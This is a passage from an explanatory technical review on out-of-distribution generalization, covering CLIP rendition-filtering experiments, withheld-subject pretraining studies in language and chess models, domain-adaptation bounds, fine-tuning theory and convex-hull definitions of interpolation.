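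The classifiers' output also explained the 2023 result. At least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned version of that dataset, or around 11 million, were renditions. LAION had only about 16 million clear renditions before the pruning, so most of them remained.

The test sets also needed cleaning. A sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-Sketch contained 49 natural images, and a set of infographics contained 134. A model trained only on photographs could classify these correctly without being able to recognize renditions, so the team removed them.

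They then trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, of which five contain photographs and seven contain renditions.

| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
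| Random sample of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

CLIP trained without renditions classified less than half as many renditions correctly as CLIP trained on the random sample. It did slightly better on photographs, so a general drop in accuracy can't explain the loss.

The swapped sets are an important control because LAION-Natural lacks ambiguous images as well as renditions, and losing the ambiguous images might have caused the drop in accuracy. Swapping in 13 million clear renditions was enough to restore accuracy. Ambiguous images probably help too, because the random sample did almost as well with only about 4.5 to 8 million renditions.

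Filtering renditions out of the training data removed much of CLIP's advantage on renditions but not its advantage on unusual photographs. The team measured effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain new, difficult or oddly posed photographs. The model trained on LAION-Natural was about as robust on these as models trained on ordinary LAION data, and more robust than ImageNet-trained classifiers.

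This second advantage may come from general features or from web photographs that resemble the test images. The 2023 pruning removed the closest matches to ObjectNet's images with little effect, but many other photographs of objects at odd angles presumably remained. None of these studies removed all such photographs, a category that would be much harder to define than drawings.

### Reconciling the two experiments

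The two studies removed different images, so their results don't contradict each other. The first removed the images closest to each test item, to address sample contamination, but left millions of other renditions in place, and CLIP mostly kept its accuracy on sketches. The second removed renditions as a category, to address domain contamination, and CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The scores are also not directly comparable, because 44.78% is for ImageNet-Sketch alone and 17.81% is an average over seven tests, one of which consists of crude doodles.

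The results suggest that CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but not necessarily close matches to the test drawings. It may be combining a familiar style with a familiar object, but neither experiment tests this directly, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues left the question open in 2023. The pruning may also have missed some drawings of the same objects in other styles.

The 2024 paper's abstract claims that web-scale training merely creates an "illusion of OOD generalization". "Illusion" is a fair word for the idea that CLIP had learned to handle styles absent from its training data, because its high scores on drawings depended heavily on having drawings in that data.

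The phrase is too strong if it means that photographs teach a model nothing about drawings. An accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories. More importantly, in another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added increasing numbers of renditions to training sets with different numbers of photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The photographs must have taught the models something useful for drawings, though most of it didn't improve their scores until they had also trained on some drawings.

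This is similar to CLIP's failure on handwritten digits, where the image features were good but the model did not connect them to the right captions. The scores for LAION-Natural are also zero-shot, so they don't show whether the model's features for a sketched dog are poor or whether it fails to match good features with the word "dog". A few renditions would help in either case. Photographs are still a poor substitute, since a small number of renditions raised accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of extra photographs did.

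The paper is inconsistent about the best mixture. Its text recommends one to three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption gives one to three renditions per photograph. Both ranges include an even split, but neither is safe to use without checking the underlying results.

The retraining experiments also covered only one pair of domains and one model design, ViT-B/32, which is among the smaller CLIP designs. The largest training set had 57 million images, while OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. The researchers argue that the result should hold for larger sets because the proportional loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. That is reasonable evidence for a somewhat larger CLIP model, but much weaker evidence for a model trained on billions of images by another method. The researchers also did not control which objects appear in each set,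 so some objects may be common in LAION's drawings and rare in its photographs.

Filtering takes a lot of compute because every new question requires training another model. The image benchmark LAION-C avoids retraining by using test images designed to be unlike the training data.

### Withholding a subject from text

The closest experiments on language models remove a subject instead of a style. Most are meant to improve safety by preventing a model from learning something people could misuse, but they also show how much a model can infer from the rest of its training data.

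In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a classifier to identify medical content in a collection of educational web text, removed it, and trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on what remained. They removed whole documents in some versions and only the medical tokens in others, including those in documents about something else.

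After token removal, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30, probably because the document filter kept some documents that contained medical passages. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. Their scores on other subjects were mostly intact, though token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

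The gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data also grew with scale. The larger filtered models learned more about other subjects, but this did not make up for the missing medical text.

Filtering may also remove practice with multiple-choice questions, so a low score could reflect an unfamiliar format. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers tested this with models trained without text related to biological risks. They gave a filtered and an unfiltered model further training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach the withheld material. The filtered model still did significantly worse on the biology test, so it seems to have lacked the knowledge.

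These results are less surprising than the ones about drawings, because a medical exam mostly tests facts, and nobody can work out a drug's side effects by reading about other subjects. A person who has seen magpies only in photographs, however, can usually recognize a drawing of one. A model that lacks medical facts may still generalize well where generalization is possible.

Chess is a better test because a few rules govern every position. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on games in which no check occurs. A check is an attack on the king that the player must deal with at once. They then gave the models positions from other games, taken just after the first check.

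When ranking only the legal replies, these models ranked the player's actual move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on games with checks. This small gap may overstate how well the models generalized, because the ranking excludes illegal moves, and a model that hasn't learned the rules for check will rank many of those highly. A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. The largest model trained without checks ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 78% of pairs, compared with at least 93% for models trained normally.

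Another of their models read games with checks but received no training signal on the replies. It gave 48% of its probability to illegal moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. So the models had learned a lot about which replies are good, but much less about the need to get out of check.

Training on a small number of examples did not teach the models the general rule either. Marosi and Antal trained one of the models on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. Its probability of a legal move rose from 57% to 90% on other knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

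### How quickly a withheld subject returns

Marosi and Antal also measured how much data a model needs to learn a skill once developers stop withholding that data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text filtered to contain only 3% of the usual share of documents about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, while an unfiltered model that was equally good on other text reached 76%. When they continued training on unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half of the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

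The model's ability to write working code took longer to recover. At first, 18% of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training on 13% as many tokens as the original training used, the figures were 37% and 41%.

Marosi and Antal tested whether pretrained chess models simply learn anything faster than a new one by teaching them a scrambled version of the rule about check, in which each correct move stood for a different one. The two versions were about equally hard for a new model. The pretrained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so at least part of their faster learning came from knowledge that fitted real chess.

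This matches the finding that models trained on more photographs need fewer drawings. It is also compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that the gap grows with scale, because they measured how well a model performs before it sees the missing subject, while Marosi and Antal measured how much of that subject it needs to see. Rathi and Radford's larger models also needed proportionally less medical text to catch up.

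*DETER* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the largest model trained without medical text matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical articles after training on about 100,000 tokens of them, roughly the length of a novel. That is too little text to teach much medicine, so a good part of the gap was probably in vocabulary and style. The result is weak evidence about how much more training the model would need to pass a medical exam.

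A model's zero-shot score on a withheld skill can be a poor guide to what it has learned. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored near the bottom on such a skill, to predict which would need less data to learn it. Predictions based on zero-shot scores were correct for only 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Predictions based on each model's progress on the rest of its training data were correct for 85%.

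## What theory says pretraining can and cannot do

CLIP did well on drawings only when its training data included some, but it needed fewer drawings if it had also trained on many photographs. Learning theory explains part of this pattern. Some results concern how much of the test conditions the training data cover, and others concern how a model behaves in conditions the data don't cover.

### What coverage guarantees

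Suppose the training distribution S is a mixture. A share α of it comes from the test distribution T, and the rest comes from other data R:

S = αT + (1 − α)R

Write ε_S(h) for the error rate of a model h on S, and likewise for T and R. The error on a mixture is the weighted average of the errors on its parts, and the error on R can't be negative, so:

ε_S(h) = α · ε_T(h) + (1 − α) · ε_R(h) ≥ α · ε_T(h)

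ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) / α

The worst case is a model that makes all its mistakes on T. If α is 0.079, about the share of clear renditions in LAION, a model with 5% error on the whole mixture has at most 63% error on renditions. If α is one in a million, the same calculation gives a limit of 50,000, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only when the error on S is smaller than α, so a model with 5% error overall could be wrong about every example in a domain that makes up 4% of its data.

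This guarantee holds for models of any size, but it is weak. It does not explain how CLIP classified 17.81% of renditions correctly after training on LAION-Natural, which contained almost no renditions. An explanation would need to describe how T relates to the rest of the data.

### When the test data differ from the training data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that doesn't require any overlap. For a task with two categories, and for every model h in a family H (such as all networks of one design), it is:

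ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The full version adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating d from a limited sample. The other terms are:

- ε_S(h) is the model's error on the training distribution.
- d(S, T), the divergence, is twice the largest difference between how often two models in H disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. Suppose two models agree on every photograph but disagree on half of the sketches. The photographs can't show which model is right about the sketches, and d is at least 1.
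- λ is the lowest total error, on S and T added together, that any single model in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves λ. On T, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate is at most ½d higher on T than on S. On S, the models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

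Broad data can shrink the divergence. If S is the mixture above, then d(S, T) = (1 − α) · d(R, T), because the part of S drawn from T adds no divergence. An α of 0.079 lowers the divergence by only 7.9%. The divergence also falls if R becomes so varied that models which agree on R rarely disagree on T, even if R contains nothing from T. This formula fits the dispute over CLIP well, since contamination raises α, whereas general robustness would require a small d(R, T).

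Broad data can't remove a conflict between the correct answers in S and T, and that conflict keeps λ high. Suppose a model uses the hour and the weather to predict whether electricity demand will be above average, and solar panels later change the right answer in 20% of cases. If the mix of hours and weather stays the same, d is zero. But any model that is right about the changed cases in one period is wrong about them in the other, so λ is at least 0.2. More records from the old period won't help, although an extra input such as the number of solar panels might. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero when one labelling rule holds in both domains and the family of models contains it.

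The bound is not much use for predicting the accuracy of a large network. Such networks are so flexible that the family probably includes pairs that agree on nearly all photographs and disagree on nearly all sketches. In that case ½d is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate. But training doesn't produce a random member of the family, so a more useful theory has to describe which one it produces.

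### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) analyzes how pretraining affects robustness in logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. In this setting, pretraining supplies the initial weights w_init, and gradient descent then adjusts them to fit the task data.

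They make two assumptions. The task inputs all lie in a subspace W, meaning that some direction of variation is missing from them. The training loss also has a minimum, which rules out data that the classifier can separate perfectly, since ever larger weights would then keep lowering the loss. With a suitable learning rate, the weights converge to:

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W)

Here w* depends only on the task data. This is because each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Those inputs all lie in W, so no step can change the part of the weights orthogonal to W. Inside W, the loss has a single minimum, and training reaches it from any starting point.

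Suppose, for example, that a model uses two features to tell cats from dogs. The task data contain equal numbers of each, with 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. Let x₁ be +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. Let x₂ be a clue visible only at night, +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Every task photograph was taken in daytime, so x₂ is always 0 in these data. The model answers "cat" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive.

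Training never changes w₂. It moves w₁ to ln 9, or about 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% probability of "cat" for an indoor photograph.

| Initial weights | Final weights | Outdoor cat by day (−1, 0) | Outdoor cat at night (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | (2.20, 0) | −2.20, "dog" | −2.20, "dog" |
| Pretrained (0.5, 3) | (2.20, 3) | −2.20, "dog" | 0.80, "cat" |

By day, the two models make the same prediction on every input. Both would do badly if most cats in deployment were outdoors, because fine-tuning has overwritten whatever the pretrained model had learned about backgrounds. At night, only the pretrained model has useful information, and this helps only if its initial weight is right. If pretraining had set w₂ to −3, the pretrained model would do worse at night than the one that started from zero.

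Harmful initial weights occur in practice too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained very sensitive to tennis balls, a category in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 did not have this sensitivity.

### Tests on images

The theorem suggests that pretraining should help with out-of-support shifts, where the test includes inputs that the task data could not reasonably have produced, but not with in-support shifts, where only the proportions or combinations change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by altering ImageNet in four ways:

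| Shift | Task data | Test data | In support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half the images have a colour tint specific to their category, the rest a random tint | All have a random tint | Yes |
| Label shift | 500 of the categories supply 20% of the images | The same categories supply 80% | Yes |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | All have a random tint | No |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | No |

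They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, CLIP and AugReg, in several ways and compared them with a network of the same design trained from scratch. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to the unseen tint and the flip, but almost none to the misleading tint or the label shift.

Pretraining did give some effective robustness to the misleading tint when 90% of the images had their category's tint, although the shift was still technically in-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images had become so rare that the test was close to out-of-support.

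The test on natural shifts compared 55 pretrained models, which other developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet alone. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. No pretrained model had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, though some had substantially more on ImageNet-Sketch. The theorem does not apply to zero-shot CLIP, which beat ResNet-101 by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, because CLIP was never fine-tuned on ImageNet.

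ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch differ in many ways besides support, so the team also split each test set into images that resemble ImageNet's and images that don't. To do this, they trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from test images and used it to estimate how much more likely each test image was to come from one set than the other. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped much more with the images unlike ImageNet's, even after the team reweighted the images to make the two groups equally difficult. But the group resembling ImageNet contained only 162 of the 50,889 sketches, too few for a precise estimate.

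The method worked less well on ImageNetV2. It placed 8,080 of the 10,000 photographs outside ImageNet's support, although they are hard to tell from the rest by eye. Pretraining barely helped with either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2 is harder rather than a new kind of data. That is plausible, but it means their measure of support does not reliably predict where pretraining will help.

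"Out of support" here refers only to the fine-tuning data. Sketches are out of support for ImageNet, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that keeping only clear photographs in ImageNet's training set made no significant difference to accuracy on renditions. But the web data used to train CLIP does include sketches. The theorem shows that the initial weights matter outside the task data, but it doesn't explain how pretraining produced good ones. A network could have learned them from sketches or from a wide range of other pictures, so these experiments don't settle the dispute about contamination.

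### Fixing the task data

If fine-tuning determines what a model does on the kinds of input its task data cover, developers can improve the model by correcting those data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on the task of recognising blond hair in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. In this set, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and fail on blond men.

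In one experiment, the training set had only 64 images: 32 photographs of women and a copy of each in which an image-editing model had switched the hair between blond and non-blond. Everything outside the hair stayed the same, so only hair colour could predict the label. CLIP fine-tuned on these images was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA, as measured by accuracy on whichever of the four groups (blond and non-blond women and men) the model handled worst. Its overall accuracy was still high.

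Pretraining contributed the variety that the small set lacked. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but they were much less accurate, even with many more images, and worse at carrying the task over from women to men. The drawback is that developers have to know about the shortcut before they can remove it.

The team found a similar pattern in satellite images, where models had to handle images from later years and also work well in poorly represented regions. CLIP pretraining and rebalancing the regions each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave more. The two methods mostly corrected predictions on different images, which suggests they addressed different problems.

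### Rare counterexamples in language tasks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining can make up for variation missing from the task data but cannot correct a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Results from language models at first seem to contradict this. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied two such correlations.

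The task in MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer is usually yes when the sentences share most of their words. HANS tests cases where this pattern fails. For example, "the lawyer who met the judge left" doesn't imply that the judge left. In QQP, a set of question pairs, two questions made of the same words usually mean the same thing. PAWS contains pairs where swapping two words changes the meaning. The table gives the percentage correct.

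| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining clearly helped on HANS, where guessing would score about 50%, but hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues attribute the gain on HANS to a small number of counterexamples in MNLI. In 727 of its 393,000 training pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not entail it. When they removed non-entailment pairs in order of word overlap, accuracy on HANS fell, and most pretrained models eventually did no better than guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause such a drop.

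The counterexamples are only 0.18% of MNLI, so a model could get all of them wrong and still be right on 99.8% of its training data. The mixture bound therefore guarantees nothing about them. A model trained from scratch apparently learned little from them, while pretrained models learned more.

QQP also has 247 counterexamples, but these were not enough. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each test, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to about 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer and have more complicated grammar than HANS sentences, which come from a handful of templates.

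These results weaken the rule that pretraining can't help with spurious correlations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that very rare counterexamples make a shift nearly out-of-support, as when 90% of the images had a misleading tint. Their theorem partly supports this. If every cat were indoors and every dog outdoors, the task data could not show whether the animal or the background mattered, and the initial weights would determine how much the model relied on each. A few counterexamples would eventually resolve the ambiguity, but gradient descent learns slowly from rare examples, so the initial weights still matter when training stops early. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

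The reply is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because most real datasets contain some exceptions to their misleading patterns and neither study gives a threshold for how rare those exceptions must be for pretraining to help.

### Shortcuts in the pretraining data

Pretraining data also contain spurious correlations. Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal to find them in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and compared CLIP's accuracy on photographs with common and unusual backgrounds. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

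| CLIP network | Pretraining data | Common backgrounds (%) | Unusual backgrounds (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

Using five times as many images hardly changed the drop for ViT-B/16. The drop was smaller for larger networks and for models trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection. This fits the theory reasonably well, since more data with the same correlation does not push a model to stop relying on it.

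The study also reports that ImageNet-trained models were more robust than CLIP on this test. That comparison is biased against CLIP, just as ImageNet-A is biased against ResNets. The team kept only the animals and backgrounds on which one CLIP model had performed poorly, so other CLIP models were likely to perform poorly too. The results support the conclusion that CLIP relies on backgrounds, but not that it relies on them more than ImageNet models do.

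Other evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds does not depend on this selection. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, which shows the same birds against different backgrounds. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) separated objects from their backgrounds before classifying them, which raised accuracy on CounterAnimal, Waterbirds and three similar tests. So the networks had often learned to recognise the object, but the background still influenced their answer. The method depends on picking out the right object, which is still difficult.

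CLIP can nevertheless be less prone to shortcuts than other classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) found it more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, though much worse with ambiguous words (such as "crane") and with text in the image. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that this kind of robustness fell sharply when researchers kept CLIP's image network fixed and fitted only a final layer to ImageNet. The features stayed the same, but ImageNet now determined how the classifier used them, much as the theorem would predict.

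### From logistic regression to large models

With two categories, fitting a final layer to fixed features is logistic regression, so the theorem applies directly if its assumptions hold. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so training on daytime photographs can change how the model uses clues visible only at night. In the theorem, the weight on such a clue stays fixed. Zhao gives a similar warning about theories of very wide networks whose features barely change in training. These theories may explain why training converges, but not how a network learns features.

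In a large model, pretraining sets the initial weights and also determines the features from which fine-tuning starts. Good features could make the animal easier to learn than its background. The theorem doesn't cover this effect because its input features are fixed. It therefore proves only for logistic regression that pretraining makes no difference inside the subspace, and this remains a hypothesis for deep networks.

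A subspace is also a poor match for the support of the task data. In the cat and dog example, a daytime input of (100, 0) lies in the subspace but is unlike anything in the task data. But 64 images span at most 64 dimensions, so when a network has hundreds of features, even an ordinary new photograph probably lies partly outside their subspace. This may be why pretraining helped so much with the small CelebA set, but it makes the line between familiar and new inputs less clear than the theorem suggests.

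The theorem also applies to training that runs until the weights converge. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP stayed substantially robust even to the misleading tint when they fine-tuned it only slightly. But it was usually less accurate on both the ordinary and the shifted images, so they did not consider this a sensible way to train.

Their rule is therefore best supported for image classifiers that developers have thoroughly fine-tuned on one task. It is less informative about a large language model that people use zero-shot, because no task data override what the model learned in pretraining. Such a model avoids the biases of a narrow task dataset, but it keeps any misleading correlations from its pretraining data unless post-training removes them.

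## Interpolation and extrapolation

We need a boundary around the training data to judge whether a model has gone beyond them, and a subspace turned out to be a poor one. Critics of neural networks have long used a different boundary, which separates interpolation (prediction between known examples) from extrapolation (prediction beyond them). They say networks can only interpolate. If so, broad pretraining helps by surrounding users' inputs with training examples and does nothing for inputs further out.

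Interpolation is easy to distinguish from extrapolation when the input is a single number. If a model is trained on electricity demand at 10 and 20 degrees, predicting demand at 15 degrees is interpolation and predicting it at 40 degrees is extrapolation. But even a small image consists of thousands of numbers, and researchers disagree about what it means for one image to lie between two others.

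### The convex hull

The most precise definition uses the convex hull, which for points on a sheet of paper is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, a point x is in the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N, where every aᵢ ≥ 0 and a₁ + … + a_N = 1

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the new point is inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation otherwise. They argue that, by this definition, interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

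Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that if N points are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, and N stays below 2^(d/2)/d, the probability that a new point from the same ball falls inside the convex hull of the first N approaches zero as d grows. For d = 100, this threshold is about 1.1 × 10^13 points, roughly 28,000 times the number of images in LAION-400M. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, for which the threshold has about 459 digits.

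A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data if there is any direction in which it is further out than every training point. A line has only two directions, so a new point rarely falls outside the hull. In thousands of dimensions, there are so many directions that nearly every new point is further out than all the training points in at least one of them.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, since these are not distributed uniformly in a ball. They used random subsets of the 512 features that a pretrained network computes for ImageNet images. With 10 features, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. Adding features can't bring a point back into the hull, so almost no test image would be inside with all 512.

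Earlier papers had made similar observations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used the same definition and pointed out that, under it, models must extrapolate even when the training and test data have the same distribution. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the convex hull of the training images.

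A new photograph of a dog can therefore count as extrapolation even when it is in distribution and well within the support of the training data. Under this definition, the claim that networks only interpolate is false. But nearly all their successes and failures are also extrapolation, so the label doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones. Balestriero and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call for definitions that relate better to how well models generalize.

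Images inside the hull can also look unnatural. The average of two photographs, for example, looks like a double exposure. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point in the training images' convex hull in pixel space. Moving the images into the hull cut a network's accuracy from over 90% to 33%.

### Hulls in a network's features

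One response is to draw the hull around the features a network computes, since these describe an image's content better than its pixels do. Yousefzadeh (2022) did this with the 64 features in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. All the test images were still outside the hull, but 78.3% were closer to it than to the nearest decision boundary, where the network would change its answer. Moving them into this hull did not change the network's accuracy.

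An image's distance from the hull gives some indication of how unfamiliar it is to a network. A photograph of a bird between parallel wires lay 2.14 units from the hull and only 0.37 from a decision boundary. After Yousefzadeh erased the wires, the image lay 0.61 from the hull and 1.23 from a boundary. But a network can still misclassify an image near the hull. When Yousefzadeh altered one picture to make the network label it an airplane, the picture's distance from the hull fell from 0.85 to 0.64.

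Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, still define extrapolation by the convex hull of the training data, but apply the term only to inputs within the scope of that data. In pixel space, CIFAR-10's test images lie outside the hull by 1% to 27% of its diameter, which they consider modest. A liver scan is outside the scope of a training set of everyday objects, though a network trained on that set may confidently label the scan a truck. The distinction is sensible, but they give no formula for scope, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a sketch of a dog is within the scope of a set of photographs.

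### Curved surfaces and distance

Another objection is that a hull is made of straight lines, while real data may follow a curve. Suppose a model has seen points on a circle at 10 and 20 degrees. A new point at 15 degrees is outside the hull, because the straight line between the first two points passes inside the circle. But the new point's angle is between theirs. On the manifold view, natural images form a curved surface with few dimensions inside the huge space of possible pixel values, and a network learns coordinates for this surface that work like the angle on the circle.

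Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the objection that interpolation should be measured along the curve on which the data lie. They generated data along a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and new points still fell outside the convex hull of the existing points. That result is correct for a hull in the original space, but it doesn't answer the objection because it doesn't measure interpolation along the curve.

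Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to find such coordinates for small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An autoencoder, a second network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and reconstructs it, compressed the 128 features in each network's last hidden layer. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the original accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all the test images were inside the hull.

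A similar network may therefore extrapolate in 64 dimensions and interpolate in eight. Compression alone can make extrapolation look like interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and mapped them onto a plane with eight standard methods. None of the maps kept every corner outside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's case for compression is stronger because the networks remained accurate, but whether they interpolate or extrapolate still depends on the choice of coordinates.

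Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful result is that a test image's distance to the nearest training image was a good guide to whether the network would classify it correctly, while membership of the hull was not. The two could be compared because about half of the test images were in the hull when the autoencoder reduced each image to 16 numbers. Images in sparse regions of the hull were at risk of being misclassified, and the network usually classified images just outside the hull correctly if they were near a training image. Bonnasse-Gahot connects this to what François Chollet calls "local generalization". On this view, networks become less reliable as inputs move away from the training data, whether or not they cross the edge of the hull.

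The weakness of this evidence is that the distances come from the trained network. If the network cannot process an image properly, it may place that image far from all others, and the distance is then partly a result of the failure. The distance can still be a useful warning while the model is in use, but it is less useful for predicting, before a model is trained, whether it will perform well in a new domain.

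### Recombining known parts

Measures based on convex hulls or distances leave out rules for combining familiar parts. People understand new sentences by combining familiar words, and a model might handle new inputs in a similar way. On this compositional account, a model can go beyond its training examples if it has learned the parts separately and how to combine them.

The accounts differ on three cases:

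| Account | New photograph of a dog | Sketch of a dog, after photographs of dogs and sketches of cats | Adding longer numbers than any in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of the raw inputs | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Distance in learned features | Near, so the model should succeed | Depends on whether the features group images by object or by style | Probably far, so the model should fail |
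| Recombination | Familiar parts in a familiar combination, so the model should succeed | The model should succeed if it represents object and style separately | The model should succeed if it has learned to add one column and to repeat that step |

For addition, we can treat each digit as a coordinate. If no number in training has more than five digits, the sixth coordinate is always zero, so any six-digit number is outside the convex hull of the training data.

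Models routinely succeed at interpolation. Whether they can extrapolate is still an open question, because the filtering experiments on CLIP did not test it directly.

Adding longer numbers is a case of length generalization, which means handling longer inputs or more steps than in training. A transformer receives information about the position of each token, and a longer number can contain positions or arrangements that were not in its training data. The model may correctly add two digits and carry the one, but still fail to match up the right digits. Cho and colleagues (2024) addressed this by building the structure of the task into how the network represents positions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and describes strong generalization in arithmetic as appearing only with this kind of help.

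### Mixtures of functions

These accounts are hard to test on a model trained on web data, because nobody knows exactly which parts and combinations the data contain. Several teams have instead trained small transformers on data they generated themselves.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on about a billion sequences of numbers. Each sequence alternated the inputs and outputs of a function f (x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on). The model had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. Since every sequence used a new function, the model had to learn in context, working out the function from the examples in the sequence without changing its weights.

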